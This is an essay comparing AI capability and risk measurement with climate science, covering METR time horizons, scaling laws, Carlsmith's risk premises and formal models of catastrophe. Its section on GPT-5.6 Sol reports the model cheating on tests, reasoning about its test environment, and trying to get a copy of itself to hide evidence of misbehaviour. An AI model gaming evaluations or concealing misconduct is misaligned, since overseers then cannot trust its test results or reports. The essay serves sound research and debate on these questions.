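An error in one of these methods need not affect the others. Uncertainty about aerosols from modern industry, for example, weakens the estimate from recent warming but not the estimate from the ice age. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined all three methods and found a two-thirds probability that sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9°C. Charney's panel had given 1.5 to 4.5°C, so four decades of work narrowed the range without moving the middle much. Clouds are still the largest uncertainty, and Hansen has argued in recent years for a value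 well above 4°C.

### How researchers measure AI systems

The best-known measurements of AI come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure called the 50 percent time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. They timed people with the right expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve, which can be written as

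chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. In its 2025 summary of the study, METR reported that the time a task takes a person strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, but said it was unclear how the results corresponded to real-world impact.

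In spring 2026, METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. A 16-hour horizon at 50 percent means that a system succeeds half the time on tasks that take human experts 16 hours, though the system itself may finish in minutes. The horizon is shorter if the system must succeed more often. At 80 percent success, Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

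METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report put the doubling time for task length at about 3.6 months.

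Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single index. Its method resembles the scoring of some school exams, which estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. The scale is arbitrary, like that of IQ. According to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's figures, and by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

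Naam reports that five points on the index have corresponded to roughly one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 14 to 16.4 points a year, horizons would double every 3.7 to 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement among estimates of climate sensitivity. The index and METR's horizons both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

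Researchers also test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a pathogen. They usually report the share of problems that a system solves. In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues gave virologists and AI systems written questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The virologists got about 22 percent right in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 got about 44 percent. The result is worrying, but it does not measure how likely a person using o3 would be to succeed in making a virus in a laboratory.

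### One model, three horizons

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks the model hid code in its interim submissions to find out the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

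| How METR treated cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

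Climate scientists also have to adjust their measurements. Sailors used to measure sea temperature in buckets of water hauled up on deck, and later at the engine intake, where readings tend to be warmer. Correcting for this change slightly reduces the estimated total warming since the nineteenth century. By comparison, the choice of scoring rule changes GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon more than twentyfold.

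METR has trouble measuring even models that don't cheat. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its latest suite contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long a person would need for them instead of timing anyone.

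### What an hour is worth

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have looked more impressive than it was.

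Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no AI measure has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, whereas one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Higher scores probably do mean better systems, but it is harder to tell whether progress is accelerating, because that depends on how much improvement each gap between scores represents.

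AI systems also do worse in real jobs than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. These figures would put the 50 percent horizon in OpenAI's own work at about two or three hours, far below the working week that The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

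Naam finds an even larger gap at 80 percent success. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for research work at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR uses completion times for skilled programmers in general, while a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. That difference is too small to explain the whole gap, which Naam says has been growing.

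Employers' standards are stricter still. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks at Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index. METR's new tasks that require judgement gave similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI systems useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

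### Seven doublings to a year of work

People use METR's results mostly to extrapolate. The group behind *AI 2027* called them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Going from 16 hours to a work year of about 2,000 hours means multiplying by 125, which takes about seven doublings (2⁷ is 128). The projected date then depends on the doubling time, counting here from March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview.

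| Doubling time | Time to a 2,000-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days, METR's estimate for models since 2024 | 1.7 years | Late 2027 |
| 4 months, a common estimate in 2026 | 2.3 years | Mid-2028 |
| 207 days, close to METR's original estimate of seven months | 3.9 years | Early 2030 |

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double depends on where the trend starts. In January, it was 196.5 days using the full series back to 2019 and 130.8 days using only models since 2023. Forecasts also depend on the starting horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 or 270 hours depending on how its cheating is treated, a gap of about four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that choice could move the forecast date for a given horizon by a year and a half. From a starting horizon of one 40-hour week, a 2,000-hour horizon is 1.7 years away at the newer 3.6-month doubling time.

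Forecasters who followed the trend have recently been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest 50 percent horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below 40 hours. If The Information's figure is right, it reached about 40 hours before the end of November. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, extrapolated an earlier trend to week-long tasks in 2028. Another group expected AI systems to do 7-minute tasks without first writing out their reasoning by 2028. The group's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

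These misses don't show that the next forecast will also be too cautious. A fitted trend shows how quickly something has grown, but gives no reason why it should continue at that speed. Horizons have grown because companies bought more computing power, found better training methods and trained models for longer on tasks that computers can mark. Any of these could slow or speed up. Climate projections also rely on such trends to estimate future fuel use, but the forcing from 427 ppm is the same however quickly the world reached it.

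### Feedback in AI research

AI progress would accelerate if AI systems did more of the work of improving AI, which resembles a climate feedback. Advocates who fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, think the feedback factor f may be close to or above 1 in AI research.

The main attempt to measure how much AI speeds up AI development is a METR report on Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026. Four researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that progress there, as measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the confidence interval at about 1.3 to 3 times.

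Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. More spending speeds up research whether or not AI is helping, so a feedback estimate has to separate the effect of spending from the effect of AI.

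METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a controlled pilot in which participants spent eight hours trying to make a piece of training software run faster. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this a cleaner measurement than the Anthropic report's, but the pilot covers one task and compares one AI model with another, so it can't show how much faster AI research as a whole is going.

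A doubled pace of research may not lead to an intelligence explosion, because researchers still need chips and time for experiments, and the speed-up could level off if those become the bottleneck. Cotra wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also, according to Mother Jones, that the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence. Climate scientists narrowed the range of estimates for climate feedbacks over decades by finding new ways to measure them.

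### What scaling laws predict

In Heatmap, Robinson Meyer called climate change "a verifiable risk" but thought worry about AI relied on "a story about exponential change and runaway growth" rather than on empirical observations. Robson, who rejects alarm about climate change, mocked Meyer for treating climate change as settled science and the perils of AI as something from Moria, the mine in Tolkien where dwarves dug too deep and woke a monster.

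Meyer is right about the catastrophe, but he goes too far if he means that the growth is only a story. METR's time horizons are observations, even if they have faults. Some regularities in AI are also surprisingly exact, especially the training scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to how well the model predicts text.

A language model learns by guessing the next fragment of a text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it guesses, and it falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the fragments that actually come next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as the model, the data and the computing power grow, over many orders of magnitude. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the equation

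L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of text fragments it trains on. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the results of their training runs. With Hoffmann's constants, a model with 70 billion adjustable values trained on 1.4 trillion fragments has a loss of about 1.94. That corresponds to giving the correct next fragment a probability of 14 percent, on a geometric average. Making both N and D ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.81, or 16 percent.

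Companies use such equations to predict results before they pay for a training run. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that it had predicted the model's final loss from much smaller training runs. This is a prediction of a measured quantity, and in that respect it is as good as many in climate science. The constants in the equations are less well established than the physics behind the forcing formula, though. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data in 2024 and got noticeably different constants.

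The laws don't directly predict what a model will be able to do. A difference as small as the one between 14 and 16 percent can separate a model that writes working programs from one that doesn't, and the laws contain no term for such skills. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 report that some abilities were still hard to predict. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from further training on tasks with checkable answers, which Hoffmann's equation does not cover. The laws also don't predict whether a model will obey instructions or how long companies will keep paying for larger runs.

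### From capability to catastrophe

Researchers can therefore predict a model's loss from its size and data, and they can measure its abilities afterwards, but no accepted equation relates those abilities to catastrophe. A system with a 2,000-hour time horizon might do a year's programming and then stop, or it might be impossible to control. Which of these happens depends on what the system would try to do, what it could get access to, and how well people could defend themselves, and a time horizon measures none of these.

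Climate science is also less certain about damage than about warming, and economists disagree widely about how much damage each degree does. But physicists can calculate the warming, and some of the damage, such as higher seas, also follows from the physics.

METR does reason from capability to risk, but mostly to infer low risk from limited capability. Its report on an earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gave a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR considered whether the model might automate AI research, or copy itself and survive outside human control, and judged it a low-risk improvement in both respects. This kind of argument works because a system that usually fails at tasks longer than a few hours is unlikely to manage something much harder. It weakens as horizons grow, and it doesn't work in reverse, because a system that could do something dangerous won't necessarily do it.

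Harlan points out that even bold forecasts of extinction often leave out how it would happen, whether through an engineered microbe, nuclear weapons, or a slower takeover of infrastructure. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by climate-policy writers, calls for the same scrutiny they brought to environmental warnings, with people examining the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind each claim of catastrophe.

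Measuring how AI systems behave is harder in one respect than measuring carbon dioxide, because an AI system may recognise that it is being tested. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it noticed the model reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was easy to see, but said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Telling a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which pre-release evaluators don't normally have.

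## The demand for a model of AI catastrophe

In May 2023 the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk that people who worry about AI had no model of the catastrophe they feared. With climate change and COVID-19, he said, anyone can look at the models, decide whether to believe them, and compare them with data. He had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, but after some twenty years of serious discussion, he said, "there isn't a single model done". A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes him at length.

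Cowen's complaint was partly political. According to the episode description, which he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to prevent something far from certain. He does expect a great deal from the technology. The Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* lists him among hundreds of signatories of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

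### What Cowen would accept

A month before the podcast, Cowen had criticised a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection would probably favour AIs over humans. Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, Cowen asked for a model with two features that the paper had neglected. One was that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so early selection should favour pleasing ones. The other was that people can give AIs incentives, as an employer does with a worker whose effort is hard to observe. Economists have shown that if the worker cares only about average pay, the right contract can get the best possible work out of him. But contract theory assumes that someone can enforce the contract, and advocates doubt that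 people could do so against a system much more capable than they are.

Cowen later asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal that had "a formal model or calibration of some sort" and concluded that the risk was fairly high. Calibration means choosing a model's constants so that it reproduces known data. According to one LessWrong user, Cowen would also read work posted only online.

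He overstated the gap a little. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues had published a proof at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that in many simple environments the optimal strategy for most goals is to keep one's options open. This is a mathematical version of the fear that AI systems will seek power. But the theorem is about perfect decision-makers in small formal environments, and it doesn't give the probability of any real-world event.

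LessWrong users set up a prediction market on whether Cowen would publicly agree by 15 October 2023 that a model of AI catastrophe existed. One of them built a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The builder reported that Cowen thought it was cool but not evidence. That was a fair response, because the builder had programmed the deception into the simulation.

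Others thought he was asking for the impossible. One asked what model, ten million years ago, could have warned ground sloths about the descendants of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees lived on another continent and would have lost a fight with a sloth, and no trend in sloth deaths would have pointed to the invention of weapons. The example is a good reason not to treat the lack of a model as evidence of safety, but it doesn't help decide which of the many dangers that nobody can model are real. Climate scientists never needed this argument, because Arrhenius had his calculation sixty years before Keeling measured any rise in carbon dioxide.

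In *Where's the foom?*, a LessWrong user looked for earlier scientific assessments of a possible apocalypse and found one from Los Alamos, where physicists in the 1940s worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen with the energy the hot gas would radiate away, and found that the losses were always greater, so the fire would go out. A commenter objected that the physicists had nuclear physics to work with, and that no comparable science of intelligence exists. The user replied that the physicists had not modelled the bomb's effects on society either, and that a model of even one core step in an AI catastrophe would be worth having.

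The most practical suggestion was to model self-improvement, with an equation such as

dA/dt = k × A^m

where A is a system's ability, including its ability to improve itself, and k and m are constants. If m is below 1, growth gradually loses pace. If m is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, and if m is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster until something else stops them. The LessWrong user who proposed work of this kind pointed out that an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can also improve itself, but hardly explodes. He suggested a test too. A model that implies an AI should have taken over the world in 1982 needs more work. Climate modellers apply the same sort of test when they check whether their models reproduce the twentieth century.

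### Carlsmith's six premises

People who answered Cowen often pointed to a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith described the route to catastrophe in six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column of the table shows the product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that all hold so far |
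|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that seek power but look useful | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
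| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5 percent. According to EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, he later raised it to more than 10 percent because AI had advanced faster than he expected. Faster progress mostly affects the first two premises. Even if both were certain, the other four probabilities would multiply to only 9.9 percent, so he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, which concern how AI systems will behave and whether people can stop them. Faster progress may also justify more pessimism about those premises, but nobody has measured how much.

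Small disagreements about each premise compound into a large disagreement about the result. Someone who assigns all six premises a probability of 50 percent gets 1.6 percent (0.5⁶), while someone who assigns each 80 percent gets 26 percent (0.8⁶), about 17 times as high.

The result also depends on how the question is framed. Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for a catastrophe, while Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists things that must all go right for people to survive. If six things must go right, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of survival is 26 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 74 percent. People who expect humanity to cope with AI as it has with other dangers will think Soares's list requires too much to go right, while those who think a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe will think Carlsmith's understates the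 risk.

These calculations combine six guesses into a final number that is no more reliable than the guesses. A person can use the calculations to check whether their view of the whole matches their view of the parts, and two people can use them to find which step they disagree about.

### An interactive version

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project turned Carlsmith's chain into a model that anyone can run in a web browser. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains how it works. A user enters six probabilities and can compare the result with those of experts whom the foundation Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median was 9.15 percent. By fitting a curve to their answers, the project estimated that about a tenth of experts would put the risk above 17 percent and a twentieth above 27 percent. Some reviewers did not accept the six-step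 breakdown, so the model could not calculate a result for them.

Users can also state how unsure they are of their own figures, and greater uncertainty had the strange effect of lowering the median estimate of risk. As the project widened the range around each of Carlsmith's numbers, the median fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent.

A smaller example with two premises shows what went wrong. Suppose you can't decide whether each has a probability of 10 or 90 percent. The four equally likely combinations give 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. The median is 9 percent, but the average is 25 percent, the same as for two premises at 50 percent each. Anyone deciding what to do needs the average, and the project found that extra uncertainty hardly changed it. In symbols,

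E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the average and cov, the covariance, measures how far x and y rise and fall together. The project treated the premises as independent, so the covariance was zero. If the two premises in the example were both low or both high, the only combinations would be 1 and 81 percent, and the average would be 41. The premises about AI may well be related in this way, since systems that are harder to align may also be harder to stop.

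The model has another set of inputs for people who distrust long chains of reasoning. They can rate broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of extinction or the fate of animals that met a more intelligent species, and choose how much weight these get relative to the chain. If the chain gives a 10 percent risk and the broader considerations give 1 percent, giving the chain three times the weight produces 7.75 percent, and equal weights produce 5.5 percent. Fellows at a workshop on the model recommended equal weights but had no data to test that choice.

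The project's best argument for such models is that they can help people agree on what to do. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades over what to do with the old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Once they had a shared model, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on the same plan, which California then wrote into law. But those organisations were arguing over a handful of options for platforms that engineers and marine biologists could inspect, so it is unclear how well the method would transfer to AI.

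### Estimates that data can contradict

Estimates of climate sensitivity also began with a good deal of opinion. Charney's panel had results from two sets of models, one giving about 2°C and the other about 4°C, and added half a degree of margin at each end to get a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The difference is that later evidence could have overturned this range. If doubling carbon dioxide warmed the world by only 1°C, we would expect well under 1°C of warming so far, but the world has warmed by about 1.4°C.

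Nothing comparable limits the estimate for Carlsmith's fifth premise. A critic can replace his 40 percent with 4 without contradicting any measurement, which cuts the final probability to a tenth. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes that one expert on AI may give 15 percent where another gives 80, which would be odd for two meteorologists forecasting rain. Meteorologists find out the next day whether it rained, so one who said 80 percent whenever the true chance was 15 would discover the error within a month and learn from it. The first premise comes closest to being testable in this way, since researchers can follow the growth of AI capabilities, but the next four have hardly been tested against data.

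### Models that leave out people

The strongest reply to Cowen came from a commenter on *A Model-based Approach*, who argued that he was asking for the wrong kind of tool. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but nobody expects an equation for whether Iran's leaders will build a bomb. Governments judge the odds of a war over Taiwan by running war games and asking experts. The COVID models that Cowen mentioned had the same limits. They calculated how an infection passes from person to person, but their assumptions about how the public would respond were largely guesswork. In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. People did change it, so the pandemic never tested that number directly.

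The reply works for some of Carlsmith's premises. Whether companies will deploy a risky system and whether governments will react in time depend on what people decide. But the third premise and much of the fourth are technical, because they concern what kind of goals a training process produces. The difficulty of predicting politicians does not excuse the lack of a tested theory for these premises.

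Climate research has a similar weak spot in its estimates of economic damage. William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, built the best-known model of what warming costs. In its 2016 version the loss, as a percentage of world output, is

loss = 0.236 × T²

where T is the warming in degrees. Martin Weitzman, the Harvard economist who warned about extreme outcomes, proposed a formula in 2012 with an extra term that grows with nearly the seventh power of temperature.

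| Warming | Loss of output, Nordhaus | Loss of output, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 50% |

The two formulas nearly agree up to 3°C, but at 6°C one predicts a bad recession and the other the loss of half the world economy. No industrial society has experienced 6°C of warming, so there is no direct evidence of which is closer. Weitzman chose his figure for 6°C by judgement, much as Carlsmith chose his for the fifth premise.

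Peer review doesn't remove the problem. In 2024 *Nature* published a study projecting that climate change would cut world income by 19 percent within 26 years. It used a formal model fitted to data and appeared in the sort of journal Cowen had in mind. *Nature* retracted the study in December 2025, after other researchers showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly affected the results. The episode also shows the value of publishing data and methods, because without them nobody could have found the fault.

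*Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on world politics, presents both subjects as mixtures of risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. By 2100, the seas may be 170 percent more acidic than before industrialisation, and the cost could be hundreds of billions of dollars a year, or much more or less. Future technology is unpredictable for a different reason. Anyone who knew exactly what the next invention would be could probably build it now.

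The chapter also gives advocates some historical support. It cites the political scientist Bentley Allan, who found that climate scientists got governments' attention by describing an uncertain and possibly catastrophic threat to security, without first turning every uncertainty into a calculable risk. Cowen's account, in which people looked at the models and then made up their minds, is therefore too simple.

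But the two unknowns are only partly comparable. The chapter quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who says she may not know what every air molecule is doing but knows which physical laws it must obey, and that "there is no equivalent for human beings". Climate scientists can confine unpredictable human choices to the start and end of the calculation and do reliable physics in between, whereas a forecast of AI catastrophe also has to account for unpredictable machines in the middle.

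### Should policy use these probabilities?

In July 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A probability can come from counting past cases, applying a theory of the process, or using judgement. AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no cases to count, and nobody has a tested theory. That leaves judgement, which deserves trust when the forecaster has a good record, but no one can build a record on events this rare. If one forecaster says 1 percent and another says 0.01 percent, both will look right if the event doesn't happen, which is the most likely outcome under either estimate. It would take hundreds of similar cases to show which forecaster was more accurate.

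Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do good even if the risk were negligible. Critics asked why a policy must make sense if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. This is a good objection, because a government that declines to use any probability still has to decide whether to pass a law. If it does nothing because the probability is unknown, it acts as if the probability were close to zero.

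How much this matters depends on how much harm the policy does. If a rule would reduce the chance of losing 8 billion people by a tenth and do harm equivalent to 1,000 deaths, it is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds about one in a million. Carlsmith and most of his critics could support such a rule without settling their argument. If a long halt to AI development would reduce the risk by the same proportion but cause 50 million deaths by delaying medicines, it is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 6.25 percent. Carlsmith's original estimate was below that threshold and his revised one is above it, so the decision depends on which guess is used, and Narayanan and Kapoor's warning fully applies. The reduction of a tenth is also a guess, and some people think a halt in one country would increase the danger by giving the lead to a less careful one.

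Governments have used uncertain estimates in climate policy. American agencies weighed regulations using an estimate of the harm done by one tonne of carbon dioxide until 2025, when the White House told them to stop except where a law required it. The estimate was as low as $1 under the first Trump administration, and the Environmental Protection Agency put it at $190 in 2023. Much of the difference came from whether the estimate counted damage outside the United States and how much less it valued future harm. Officials could still argue about the price because they agreed on what they were pricing, and each tonne adds some warming whichever estimate is right.

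### Models since 2023

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* is the closest of the later attempts to a calibrated one. Its authors fitted it to METR's time horizons, and in one version assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The starting horizon has little effect in a model like this. A horizon of 15 minutes reaches a 2,000-hour work year in about 30 months, and one of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, reaches it in about 40.

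A physicist published a long critique of the model in 2025, and Cowen wrote that the episode vindicated his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". The blogger Mowshowitz replied in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the critique was public peer review, and that the traditional kind is "completely broken here". He accepted several of the critique's points, including that the model shouldn't give a 5.8 percent chance of superhuman AI programmers in 2025 if the horizon is 15 nanoseconds, though he said the forecasters had meant the acceleration to start only around the present. Run backwards, the model also implied that the algorithms behind AI were already improving 66 percent faster than in 2022, while one of its forecasters had estimated 3 to 30 percent.

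Mowshowitz's main defence was that people have to make decisions now, so a flawed estimate with published reasoning is better than none. That is reasonable, but the critic examined the model only because a video about *AI 2027* had drawn millions of views. A referee could have found the same faults first. The model also covers only the timing of AI's progress, not the catastrophe.

Others answered Cowen in economic terms. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* starts from a textbook economy in which people trade the goods they own. One trader is a superintelligent AI, which can kill everyone else and take their goods before trading starts. The post sketches a proof that an equilibrium in which it does so always exists, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The result follows almost immediately, since owning everything is at least as good as owning a share. The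 post admits that adding the option to kill everyone feels "almost like cheating".

The assumption that the AI would certainly succeed does most of the work. If it succeeds with probability p and gets nothing when it fails, it should attack only when

p × (value of everything) > value of what it gets by trading

An AI that could get 60 percent of what it values by trading should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. One commenter pointed out that attacking is worth even less if living people would go on producing things the AI wants. Using the model requires values for the chance of success, p, and for the gains from trade, and nobody has measured either. The post ends by asking people who think the risk is minimal to meet Cowen's demand for a model too.

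In 2024 the economist Charles Jones published a formal model, in a refereed journal of the American Economic Association, of how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. Under one common assumption about how much people value extra income, a one-in-three chance of extinction could be worth taking. Under another equally standard assumption, people should accept very little risk. Jones's model has the form Cowen wanted, but its user has to supply the risk of extinction.

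*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) comes nearest to meeting Cowen's request. In its model, competing firms use machines to make goods for people and to make more machines. Some machines steer production towards making copies of themselves. Firms could remove these if they could see perfectly what each machine was doing. When they can't, the self-promoting machines displace the useful ones, and in the only stable outcome people's consumption falls to catastrophic levels. Competition produces this result without any machine deciding to attack anyone.

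In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowen welcomed a draft and wrote that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". He also listed assumptions he would change. Rising costs could stop the machines from multiplying indefinitely, people could offer them contracts instead of only destroying the ones they catch, and selfish machines might crowd out other machines instead of people. He had asked for this kind of argument, in which critics can name an assumption and work out what happens without it. But the model is not calibrated, so it shows how a catastrophe could follow from its assumptions but not how likely one is. None of these attempts combines a formal model, a fit to data and a conclusion that the risk is high.

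Cowen remains unconvinced. In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he called the selection pressures on AI models "relatively benign". His main exception was the military, which will pay for models that are good at killing and following orders, though he thought the danger there would come from the people giving the orders. Like Hendrycks in 2023, he made his case without a formal model, and modeling it would require the same missing measurements.

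## Harm already visible as a test of the warnings

Many people judge a warning by whether the danger has hurt anyone yet, which is a simpler test than Cowen's. Leah Stokes, who teaches environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, applied it in September 2026. Harlan reports that she complained that AI was taking up all the public's attention. She argued that the existential threat from climate change, unlike the one from AI, was not hypothetical, because it was already killing people. She cited the summer's heatwaves in Europe and an ice collapse in Nepal in August.

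### Which danger comes first

Prideaux, who also accepts the climate warning, takes a similar view in *Climate Burns Louder Than AI*. She recalls a friend saying that people should fear AI more than climate change. Prideaux had lived through a wildfire, and called climate change "a present wound". She ranks AI below climate change but accepts that it carries existential risk.

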